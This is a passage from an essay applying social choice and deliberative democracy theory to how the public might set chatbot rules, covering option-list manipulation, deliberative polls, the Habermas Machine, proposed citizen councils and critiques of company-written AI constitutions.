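The study is small and can't separate the effect of the voices from the effects of the displayed support or the personal stories. Still, it gives some evidence that people accept a loss more readily when they can see who disagreed with them and why. An organizer could reasonably use such a tool after a real vote.

Participants' acceptance in this experiment can't have come from the decisions' authority, because their votes hadn't produced the decisions. Supporters of the minimum wage proposal were told it had failed, and opponents were told it had passed. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, but decided they must be after hearing a recording of their own voice. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had selected the profiles to match the result.

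The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which concerns people's beliefs about authority, from normative legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive idea, as do Fulay and colleagues when they measure *perceived* legitimacy. A developer needs evidence of people's beliefs to know whether users will tolerate a rule. To know whether it has a duty to follow the rule, the developer needs to know how the participants reached it. People may trust a staged vote or resent a fair one, so perceived legitimacy may not match normative legitimacy.

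Some participants made a similar distinction. One complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was no reason, and wanted to know whether the policy was good for business. Another felt obliged to honor a decision they thought was wrong, but still free to protest and write letters about it.

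## Does deliberation remove the dependence or make it harmless?

Deliberative democrats, who hold that people should give one another reasons before they vote, would side with the participant who objected that majority support was no reason. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) defines deliberation as a procedure designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion.

Deliberation might change what people want, so that the same option wins on every reasonable list. Or the result might still depend on the list, but deliberation might give it authority regardless of what another list would have produced.

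If discussion brought everyone to the same ranking, their shared favorite would win on any list that included it. Elster (1986) describes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas as holding that politics should aim at rational agreement rather than compromise. But List points out that very few organizations manage to make decisions purely by consensus, with the Quakers as the usual example of a group that does.

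### How a shared line prevents cycles

Discussion might help even if people go on disagreeing. In *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, so that they fit one line, as in the fasting example. He concluded that deliberative democracy is less vulnerable to arbitrary counting rules and strategic voting.

That line runs from refusing (A) through warning first (B) to answering freely (C). The 55 people who favor B or C are all closer to B than to A, so they prefer B to A. Likewise, the 65 who favor A or B all prefer B to C.

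The argument is the same with more options. If people are lined up by their favorites, the middle person prefers their own favorite to anything on its left. Everyone to the middle person's right agrees, because the other option is further from them in the same direction. Together they make up more than half of any group with an odd number of people. The same reasoning applies to options on the right, so the middle favorite beats every other option one to one, and it still wins if the organizers remove any of the losers. List adds that nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote of this kind as long as preferences are single-peaked, which would also address Riker's worry about undetectable manipulation.

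Dryzek and List (2003) used this idea in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* to reconcile the two fields, which most scholars thought were at odds. They argued that deliberation can create the conditions for meaningful votes. On their view, Arrow's theorem and related results show that democracy needs deliberation, not that it is impossible.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the mechanism with energy policy. People might first come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where each option falls on that trade-off. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still and costs more again. Finally, each person picks a favorite and ranks the others by their distance from it. Some will still want coal and others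 wind, but they agree on what the issue is about. List and colleagues call this *meta-agreement*.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues were the first to test this idea empirically. They used data from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed. In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question panels of experts and policymakers, and answer the original questions again.

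The researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and used the share of participants whose rankings fitted it as the score. A score of 1 means that everyone's ranking fits. The score is always above zero because some line will always fit many people's rankings. If nobody ranks two options equally, the lowest possible score is 2/3 with three options and 1/3 with four.

Across nine polls and 13 issues, the score rose by an average of 0.101, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted a common line after the discussion. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered how neighboring towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options run naturally from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to state requirements.

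On three issues that had already received a lot of public attention (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and New Haven's airport), the average score did not rise. Riker had expected a similar limit. He accepted that discussion could prevent cycles by giving voters a common view, but only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without getting much attention. How a chatbot should answer a question about fasting is probably important but little discussed, while the question of whether it should take sides on abortion may, like the monarchy, have already had a lot of attention.

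There is good evidence that the discussion itself caused the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Each half's score on revenue sharing rose mostly or entirely during the stage when it discussed that topic. Participants who finished with more factual knowledge also moved further, by 0.147 on average, compared with 0.052 for the rest. Participants were not simply converging on the same answer, since agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues.

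It is less clear that discussion removes menu-sensitivity. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion and still had one afterward, so deliberation did not create one on any of them. List and colleagues found in simulations that a Condorcet winner becomes more likely as the score rises, but a high score does not guarantee one. The vote on political questions scores 0.75, because 75 of the 100 people fit a line from the neutral summary (N) through the chatbot's opinion (O) to refusal (R), yet it has a cycle. If 49 people ranked the rules N, O, R, another 49 ranked them O, R, N, and two ranked them R, N, O, the score would be 0.98 and the majorities would still form a cycle.

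The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas. List wrote in 2017 that it was still an open question whether the effect would extend to other issues or much larger groups.

Computer simulations give mixed support. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated people adjusted their rankings toward those of others with similar views. This made cycles rarer only when they considered a wide enough range of others, and it also produced herding, which left fewer distinct rankings. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that discussion tends to create incoherent group preferences when the simulated participants are strongly biased toward their own opinions, whether or not they reach meta-agreement. Simulations depend on assumptions about how people change their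 minds, so they can't refute the polls. But they are a reason not to expect the same benefit from a website where strangers hold firmly to their opinions as from a moderated weekend of discussion.

### Counting the votes after a discussion

Single-peaked preferences protect a pairwise vote but not a plurality count. In the fasting example, preferences are single-peaked from the start, yet refusing still wins under plurality because the other 55 people split their votes.

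The New Haven poll shows that a plurality result can still depend on the option list after real deliberation. After the discussion, 23 people put full local control first, 51 chose voluntary agreements, 44 chose state incentives and 12 chose state requirements. Voluntary agreements had the most first choices and were also the Condorcet winner. If the organizers had left out state requirements as unrealistic, and the 12 people who favored them had moved to the nearest option on the line, state incentives would have won the plurality count by 56 to 51. In a pairwise vote, voluntary agreements would still have beaten state incentives, by 74 to 56 if everyone's ranking fitted the line.

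List credits Coleman and Ferejohn, and Jack Knight and James Johnson, with separating two problems that Riker's critics often treat as one. A result is *unstable* if majorities form a cycle, and *ambiguous* if it depends on the voting procedure. List also cites Knight and Johnson in support of the idea that discussion can reduce instability. Organizers would still need to choose a good counting method.

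Single-peakedness also cannot make up for an option that nobody offers. If the fasting list contained only A and C, C would win by 55 to 45. Even if the participants agreed completely that the issue was caution against permissiveness, B, the winner on the full list, could not win unless someone proposed it.

### Who decides what the issue is about

The rankings in the vote on political questions don't fit any single line, but discussion could change them so that they do. The winning rule then depends on which line the voters settle on. In each row of the table, everyone keeps their first choice, and one group of voters swaps its second and third choices to fit the line.

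| What the group takes the issue to be | Order on the line | Who changes their ranking | Pairwise winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of its own judgment the chatbot shows | R, N, O | The 35 move N above R | N |
| How candid the chatbot is | O, R, N | The 40 move R above O | R |
| How much information the user gets | N, O, R | The 25 move O above N | O |

(The second line assumes that people come to share the view of the 35 that a neutral summary is evasive, so that an open refusal is more candid.)

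In all three cases the preferences end up perfectly single-peaked, and the same option wins if either loser is removed. But the result would still be arbitrary if the group could just as reasonably have seen the issue another way, and a recount of the final rankings would not reveal that.

This gives whoever writes the briefing materials a lot of influence. A booklet that compared the rules by how much information they give users would favor O without recommending it. The New Haven experiment is somewhat reassuring, because most of the change happened during the weekend rather than while people were reading at home. But the participants brought what they had read into the discussion and questioned panels of experts.

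The economist Jonathan Aldred suggested that participants might copy their rankings from political elites. List and colleagues reply that the best-informed participants moved the most, which suggests they were thinking for themselves. I find this only partly convincing, because those who learned the most may also have absorbed the most of the organizers' framing. Organizers could test this by giving two random halves of a sample equally accurate booklets, each built around a different dimension, and comparing the winning options.

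### Discussion that creates a cycle

Discussion can also raise considerations that don't fit on a single dimension. As List reports, the political theorist David van Mill objected that an open discussion may leave people with preferences that are still subject to the paradoxes of voting. Organizers could prevent this by restricting the discussion, but the restrictions might undermine the freedom and equality that give the outcome its legitimacy.

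Suppose someone in the fasting discussion mentions that some people who ask this question have eating disorders. Of the 45 participants who favor refusing, 20 conclude that a warning wouldn't stop such a person and would mainly let the company blame the user, so they now rank answering with a warning last. The 20 whose first choice is a warning become more worried about answers without one, and now prefer refusing to answering freely. Answering with a warning still beats refusing by 55 to 45, but answering freely now beats answering with a warning by 55 to 45, and refusing beats answering freely by 65 to 35. Everyone has learned something relevant and kept their first choice, but there is no longer a Condorcet winner, because each option loses to one of the others.

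Aldred raised the related objection that many issues can't be reduced to one dimension. List replied that majorities can avoid cycles under a weaker condition. Amartya Sen showed that it is enough if any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This makes it more realistic to hope that deliberation will prevent cycles, though the fasting group doesn't meet this condition either once it has heard about eating disorders.

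A theorem of List's shows that the discussion itself can depend on the option list. He treats deliberation as a process that turns each set of starting rankings into a set of final rankings, and he asks five things of it:

- It can start from any combination of rankings.
- Everyone finishes with a coherent ranking.
- If everyone starts with the same ranking, they keep it.
- People don't always ignore their own starting views.
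- How people finally rank two options depends only on how they all ranked those two at the start.

With more than two options, the only process that satisfies all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. So if a discussion changes minds and meets the first four conditions, people's views of a third option must sometimes affect how they rank the other two. List thinks this is often reasonable, because people learn from hearing about other options. But removing R before a discussion may therefore have a different effect from removing it afterward, and organizers will miss that difference if they only recount the final rankings.

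### Reasons that the people bound by a result can accept

Deliberation might still give a result democratic authority even if a different option list would have changed it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989) that outcomes are legitimate if and only if they could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. Neither standard requires a popular will that exists before the discussion, so Riker's argument against such a will doesn't apply to either standard.

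Everyday agreements give these philosophers some support. If two friends talk over where to eat and settle on an Italian restaurant, neither can back out just because a different list of restaurants would have led to a different choice. But if both prefer Thai food and then learn that a Thai restaurant has opened next door, they have a good reason to reconsider. If one of them knew about it and kept quiet, the other also has grounds for complaint.

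Participants who never saw an option are like the friends who hadn't heard of the Thai restaurant. In the fasting discussion, they might say B is better than C because users should know the danger, and better than A because adults can decide for themselves. Both are good reasons, but they support D (asking why the user wants to know) at least as well as B, since the chatbot can still warn and answer afterward. The discussion has therefore justified choosing B over A and C, but not over D, which 70 of the 100 would have preferred.

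In Cohen's ideal procedure, equal participants can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions and criticize each other's proposals. If participants had these powers and nobody thought of D, the developer can reasonably follow B until somebody does. If the organizers fixed the list, the exercise falls short of Cohen's ideal even if the result is stable.

Existing exercises tend to provide only part of what he asks for. Anthropic's participants could add statements but had no discussion in which to defend them. Participants in a deliberative poll can discuss the options at length, but they answer the same questions before and after. Democracy Journal reports that a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the list of proposals for one of Fishkin's polls, on reforms to democracy.

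Cohen's and Habermas's standards are also permissive, because they concern what people *could* agree to. After a good discussion, 100 reasonable people might be able to accept any of the three rules for political questions, in which case the standards would not oblige the developer to adopt a particular one. That duty has to come from what the participants actually choose, and if they are still divided, they have to vote, which raises all the problems of counting.

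The rule must also be justified to the millions of users who would live with it, hardly any of whom take part in the discussion. The philosopher Cristina Lafont warns that the ideals of deliberation and democracy can conflict, because a procedure can be deliberative without being democratic. A well-run weekend discussion among 200 people is an example. Organizers can reduce this problem by publishing the participants' reasons, so that other users can judge whether those reasons apply to them and suggest options the group overlooked.

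### When a model writes the candidates

A language model can write new options during a deliberation. In 2024, a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to help people find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model uses their opinions to write possible group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank these, and the system combines the predicted rankings using a rule such as the Schulze method. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The participants rank those, then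 choose between the original winner and the revised winner. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

The experiment involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead. Groups were less divided afterward, and the revised statements gave minority views more weight than the minority's share of the group.

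Much of the selection happens before any person votes. The 2024 system had no mechanism to make its candidate statements representative, and checked only that they weren't identical. Running the first model again on the same opinions could produce other candidates and perhaps another winner. The second model's predictions can also be wrong, especially for people who write in nonstandard English. A statement they would have supported may then lose the predicted election, and they would never see it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. As another remedy, Low and colleagues point to work on methods for choosing several statements that are guaranteed to represent a group's opinions in proportion.

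These systems make robustness checks unusually easy. Organizers could generate 20 separate lists from the same opinions and check whether the winning options describe the same policy in different words. If they don't, the participants could choose among the winners directly.

Larger groups would need a more complicated process. Tessler and colleagues imagine dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But assigning residents to different tables would produce different first-level statements, and so change what the later rounds combine. Tessler and colleagues also warn that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce short, bland statements. On the Habermolt website,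 the statements that represented many agents well tended to be vague.

The process also lacks part of what deliberative democrats value. Participants in the 2024 experiments never spoke to one another, so they didn't defend their views to people who disagreed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this may sacrifice trust and empathy, though it may also encourage honesty. Some critics also object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be structured toward consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Elster reads Habermas differently, but whoever is right, a system that searches for the most acceptable statement may pass over a disagreement that a developer needs to know about.

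People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The study did not test how well an AI mediator performs. If skeptics stay away from deliberations on how AI should behave, the remaining participants will not represent the public's views on AI.

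Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want to keep language models at a distance from formal democratic decisions. They favor using AI to help people find information, express themselves and understand others, and they warn that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. Tessler and colleagues don't intend the Habermas Machine to make binding policy on its own either, and they treat its statements as proposals that people can criticize, revise, approve or reject. That gives participants a veto, but five people could all approve a statement even though they would have preferred one that the system discarded before they saw it.

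## Does it matter who wrote the option list?

Participants can't choose an option that someone removed before the vote, and that person may have wanted another option to win. A company that will have to train its chatbot on the result has a clear interest in it. Comparing cases with the same list and the same votes but different list authors can help show whether this affects a vote's authority.

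### The same votes with three different authors

The 100 people ranked three rules for political questions: the neutral summary (N), the chatbot's opinion (O) and refusal (R). Suppose members of the public suggested all three, but the organizers want a simple ballot with only two. They can choose among three pairs, and each pair has a different winner.

| Rules on the ballot | Rule left out | Winner |
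|---|---|---|
| N and O | R | N, by 65 to 35 |
| O and R | N | O, by 75 to 25 |
| N and R | O | R, by 60 to 40 |

Suppose the ballot offers N and O, so the neutral summary wins. The result is menu-sensitive, because the other two lists were just as defensible. There are three ways the ballot might have come about:

- The organizers drew two of the three suggestions out of a hat.
- An elected committee picked the two rules, published its reasons, and will face the voters again in two years.
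- The company that trains the chatbot picked them.

In each case, 65 of the 100 people prefer the winner to the only other option. But 60 would have preferred refusal, and their grounds for complaint depend on who left it off the list.

If the organizers drew the two options at random, those 60 people were unlucky. Refusal had the same one-in-three chance of being left off the ballot as the other rules, and nobody decided that its supporters should lose. But with hundreds of public suggestions, the organizers could easily draw two bad ones, and a campaign group could improve its odds by submitting the same rule a thousand times.

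If the elected committee left refusal out, the 60 people can read its reasons, argue against them and vote against its members. The committee could have manipulated the list as easily as the company could, but voters can punish it, and its successors can put refusal on the next ballot. (This is worth less if few voters notice what was missing, or if most of the chatbot's users live in other countries.)

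If the company left refusal off the list, users who wanted it can complain or stop using the chatbot, but they can't replace the people who wrote the list.

Who wrote the list also affects how much an outsider can learn from the vote. Suppose someone who sees only the published result thinks there is a 50% chance that refusal would have beaten the neutral summary. If the options were drawn from a hat, the absence of refusal doesn't change that estimate. But suppose the company chose the options, wants neutral summaries to win, and has done enough market research to predict the votes. It always leaves refusal out when refusal would win, but only a third of the time when refusal would lose, because then it has no need to exclude it. Once the outsider sees that refusal is missing, the chance that it would have won rises to 75%. The same votes are then weaker evidence that the public is content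 with neutral summaries.

### Dahl's agenda criterion

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that people who don't control their own agenda don't fully govern themselves. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) gives five criteria for a democratic process. Members must have equal votes and equal opportunities to make their views known and to learn about the alternatives. Most adults must have these rights. And the members must have the exclusive opportunity to decide how matters get onto the agenda and, if they choose, which ones do.

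Dahl illustrates the agenda criterion with an association whose richest members want to control it. They can't get extra votes, so they propose a committee, open only to the largest property holders, that decides which matters the others may discuss and vote on. Every member can still speak, learn and cast an equal vote. But the committee can be fairly confident of never losing a vote, because it keeps proposals that would hurt its interests off the agenda.

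A company that writes its own option list is in the same position as that committee. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes the exercises that AI companies have run so far because the companies set the agenda and key questions are often excluded. OpenAI's collective alignment study, for example, used prompts that the company had selected in advance.

The elected committee could satisfy Dahl's criterion. His wording seems to allow delegation, since the public can decide *how* matters reach the agenda without choosing each one itself, as long as it can take the power back. Drawing rules from a hat stops anyone from steering the vote, but it does less well on Dahl's criterion if the company chose the method, because the company then decided how rules would reach the ballot. The participants could fix this by choosing the lottery themselves.

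Carpenter (2023) notes in *Agenda Democracy* that James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau each designed an ideal republic in which the people voted on proposals that came from somebody else. Harrington, writing in the 17th century, compared this to two girls sharing a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses, the first has a reason to cut fairly. The comparison doesn't fully fit an option list, because the girl has to divide the whole cake, while a company that writes the list can leave options out.

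According to Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios?*, both elite theorists and ordinary practitioners in ancient Greece thought democracy required ordinary citizens to share widely in setting the agenda as well as to decide matters. In Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot prepared the assembly's business. Organizers could copy this by asking one random group to write the list and another to vote on it. Nobody could then choose the list's writers for their views, and the writers could still reject bad suggestions, which wouldn't be possible if the options themselves were drawn at random.

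Dahl did not expect anyone to meet his criteria in full, and he thought no state ever had. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood use the criteria to assess deliberative polls and similar small assemblies. They argue that a political order can fall somewhat short and still be democratic, and that not every institution within it has to meet all five. A poll whose organizers choose the topic can still be one useful step in a longer process.

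This is a fair defense of a poll that advises an elected government, because citizens can influence the government's agenda in other ways, such as elections and petitions. It is weaker for a poll that advises a company, because no other step in the process gives the public control over what the company asks.

### Power that nobody uses

The company's staff may have considered all three rules in good faith and thought that N and O would make the most informative ballot. Republican political theorists, whose view the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive, would still see a wrong. (Their name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party.) They hold that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power. Republicans call this *domination*. An enslaved person whose master never gives an order is still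 not free, because the master could start at any time.

The company in the example could have got any of the three rules by choosing which one to leave off the list. The participants got an honest list because the company chose to give them one. For a republican, this power makes the company's authorship objectionable, even if drawing the options at random would have produced the same ballot.

Republican theorists object to *uncontrolled* power, even when nobody uses it. They don't object to every power to interfere. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, since a hundred neighbors could always gang up on one person. The elected committee could have fixed the outcome too. But courts and police restrain the neighbors, and elections and published reasons restrain the committee, though imperfectly.

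A company can't supply this kind of control by promising to behave well, or even by setting up its own supervisor. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and will fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They say they modeled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that self-regulation works there only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. No equivalent agency oversees the new authority.

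People choosing an app can switch if they dislike a company's chatbot, which gives the company a partial answer to the charge that it dominates them. But *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) notes that models often operate behind the scenes of other tools, so people may not know which company's values are affecting them. People also can't always switch. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles Superior Court began working with an AI company in March 2026 on legal research, case summaries and drafting. Someone with a case before that court can't ask it to use a different model.

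Under the domination argument, the participants have a complaint against the company, but the company is still bound by the result. Suppose the company offered only N and O because it expected opinions to win. When N wins, it announces that it won't adopt neutral summaries after all, because the public never had the chance to vote for refusal. The company would be benefiting from a defect it created, and the 65 people who prefer N to O could reasonably hold it to the vote. But it couldn't tell the 60 people who wanted refusal that the public had decided against them.

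### How instability adds to the author's power

Whoever writes the list has less power when one option beats each of the others. In the original fasting example, warning first (B) beats both refusing (A) and answering freely (C). Suppose the organizers again want a ballot with two options. B wins if it is on the ballot, and otherwise C beats A by 55 to 45, so no such ballot makes the chatbot refuse. A list writer who wants free answers has to leave out B, the compromise that would have won, and a single participant who notices can ask for it to be put back.

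This assumes the organizers count votes head to head. Under plurality rule, A wins on the full list, so the author would regain some power by also controlling the counting rule.

On political questions, whoever writes the option list can make any of the three rules win by leaving out one of the others, and no omission looks more suspicious than another. If all three rules are on the ballot, the winner depends on the order of the votes or on the counting rule, so the power passes to whoever chooses those.

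The right to add options is a strong check when there is a Condorcet winner, because someone only has to propose it. When preferences form a cycle, participants also need some protection against whoever runs the count, such as a counting rule fixed in advance or a public lottery to decide the order of votes. They need this protection more for choices such as budgets, where McKelvey's theorem suggests that someone who controls a series of proposals could lead majority votes to almost any outcome.

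As a robustness check, organizers who know everyone's full ranking can count how many options would have won on some reasonable list, which measures how much power the list's author had. With two-option ballots, all three options could have won on political questions, and two could have won on fasting, one of them only if the author left out B. A cycle makes the fairness of the list much more important, because the list can decide everything the votes leave open, even if proceduralists are right that a cycle doesn't harm anyone's equal standing.

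### Why somebody has to close options

Dahl's criterion can seem impossible to apply on a large scale. After moderation, the list in Anthropic's public exercise had 275 statements, and comparing every pair would take 37,675 votes. Somebody has to shorten such a list before people can choose from it. Carpenter expects agendas in democracies to be mostly tightly controlled, often in undemocratic ways. He puts his hope in petitions, protests and advocacy campaigns that can force a neglected issue back onto the agenda. In Britain and the United States, for instance, opponents of slavery had to petition legislatures to take up the subject because many people assumed that legislatures could not or should not do so.

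So the better objections to an exercise are that whoever wrote the list had no good reason for leaving an option out, or that nobody else could add it back. The fact that somebody wrote the list isn't a good objection by itself.

Organizers can justifiably leave some options off the list without asking anyone first, such as a rule that would let a chatbot produce child sexual abuse material. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, note that American law can require a company's rules to forbid this and that every major developer already does. A list that included such a rule would be less defensible than one that left it out, so a robustness check can ignore that list.

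Expertise can also justify removing an option, but experts and the public can divide the work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens' assemblies deliberate about values and acceptable risk, while specialists diagnose technical incidents. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within bounds that an assembly had already set. Organizers could handle option lists similarly by having participants first agree on the grounds for removing an option, such as a serious risk to people other than the user, and then having specialists judge which options those grounds rule out. Frazier's research agenda for a group of scholars and practitioners raises the similar possibility that the public might set the limits within which models' values can differ. Deciding which positions fall outside those limits would also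 be a public question.

Leaving out an option is hard to judge when the reason is sincere but also convenient. A company might leave out the option to refuse because a chatbot that won't discuss politics sells badly. That is a legitimate business concern, but the company should report that participants preferred neutral summaries among the rules it considered commercially acceptable. It might also describe a commercial worry as a safety worry, which outsiders would find hard to detect if they never saw the omitted option.

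One remedy is to keep the option on the ballot and mark it as one the company doesn't intend to carry out. The company would keep its veto, but everyone could see how many people it had overruled. This would not work for options that are dangerous even to describe, but few rules about chatbot manners are.

### Councils that choose from somebody else's list

In the United States, the government can't simply write a company's rules itself. McMullan and Frazier argue that documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain expression that the First Amendment protects, so a law that dictated their values would probably fail in court. The government has more freedom as a customer, because it can decline to buy models whose rules don't meet its specifications.

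*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) builds its proposal around that freedom. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Frazier doesn't want Congress to choose, because so many Americans distrust it that a large share would reject whatever it decided.

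The council would select constitutions but not draft them. Its options would come from the leading AI companies, a handful of research organizations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would check that submissions had the key components and posed no undue risks, but would not select among them. If submissions that failed this check could not reach the council, CAISI would control part of the list, and an administration that disliked a submission could pressure CAISI.

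The signature route lets outsiders add an option to the list, which they have not been able to do in the companies' own exercises. But it is demanding, because a group has to write a whole constitution as well as collect the signatures, and AI companies have far more practice at writing constitutions.

When a council chooses among whole documents, the people who write them can also tie popular rules to unpopular ones. Carpenter recalls one of Riker's examples, in which Senator Chauncey Depew delayed a constitutional amendment for the direct election of US senators by bundling it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. If every constitution in the pool that requires neutral summaries also lets the chatbot answer freely about fasting, the council can't have the first rule without the second. Frazier would let later councils amend the constitutions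 they inherit, which would help, but the first council would still have to choose among the bundles it was given.

The council would have an advantage over an exercise that has to produce a single winner, because it could approve several constitutions without resolving the cycle. If three constitutions differed only in whether the AI responds to political questions with neutral summaries, opinions or refusal, the council could approve all three. Each company would then choose among them, so it would have discretion only among rules the council had accepted. This reverses the usual arrangement, since citizens would write the final list and the company would pick from it.

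Frazier and Reddie would instead have randomly selected citizens help officials judge the AI models they buy. Panels would decide hypothetical cases and explain their reasoning, and a new federal commission would compare their answers with the models' answers. The panels would reach their own conclusions, so they wouldn't have to choose from a list of answers. But committees within the commission would write the cases and assemble the facts and arguments.

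The two authors are confident that the panels would resist political capture because "no one can pack a lottery." A lottery protects the choice of panelists but not the choice of cases. They acknowledge that the commission is more exposed to capture and recommend the US Sentencing Commission's safeguards, under which no party may hold more than a bare majority, members serve staggered six-year terms, and presidents can remove them only for cause. They also admit that on technical subjects the results would be only as good as the committee's record. The cases would stay sealed until the test so that companies couldn't train their models on them. This is sensible, but nobody outside could object to a slanted case until afterward, so the commission would need to publish the cases once each round ended.

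### Assemblies that would start or stay outside the companies

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a process that begins with the AI companies and then relies on them less. She worries that there may be little time, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. First, the companies' models would ask people open questions, such as what AI should never be allowed to do, and turn the answers into a draft global constitution. People would then deliberate with one another online and could replace parts of the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or supersede the text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

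Participants in the first stage could raise anything they liked, but the companies' models would select which answers went into the draft. Landemore acknowledges the danger, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that 25 leading models often gave more extreme answers on questions of values than the average person in 88 countries. She thinks several models working together would leave a better record of their disagreements than one model would, though a few companies would still control all of them.

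Participants could check the authors more strongly at each stage, and by the last stage they could throw out the original draft. But the stages with the strongest checks take the longest. If time runs out, the world would be left with the draft the companies had influenced most.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments from the start. It would consider how fast AI development should go, not how chatbots should behave. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if the AI companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. An option list written by one interested party has the same problem, even if its author is honest.

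An independent secretariat could write the option list instead of the parties with the most to gain, but it could still steer an assembly by choosing its questions. To meet Dahl's criterion, the assembly's members would need the power to rewrite those questions and add their own proposals.

### Constitutions that companies write

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) name five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and thank external reviewers. They call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and expect to revise it. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from a handful of outside experts, but without input from the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

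Anthropic controlled both the options and the final choice, and the public's only check was to criticize the document. Nobody outside the company voted, so there was no result that a different option list could have changed. But there was also no public decision that could give the document democratic authority, though it may still be legitimate.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects to this arrangement in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). He praises the constitution's seriousness but argues that publishing a text doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He thinks the constitution's thoroughness makes matters worse, because it appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) makes the broader complaint that a few private firms are writing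 the rules of a new political order without input from citizens.

Abiri is right that transparency and authorization are different. His worry about thoroughness is less convincing, because a detailed public text also gives critics something specific to challenge, even though they have no way to make the company change it.

He is also frustrated that Anthropic ran its public exercise in 2023 and then, by his account, used none of its lessons in the new constitution. He describes the roughly 50% overlap between the public's principles and the company's as 50% divergence. The figure is weak evidence of either agreement or divergence, since it may partly reflect the exercise's design.

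His strongest example concerns which decisions the constitution covers. Anthropic states in the document that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that the limits it relied on were in its contract, not its constitution. The public would have had no say in that dispute even if it had written the whole constitution. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Carpenter quotes, called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power," and he included the power to decide what counts as a public question.

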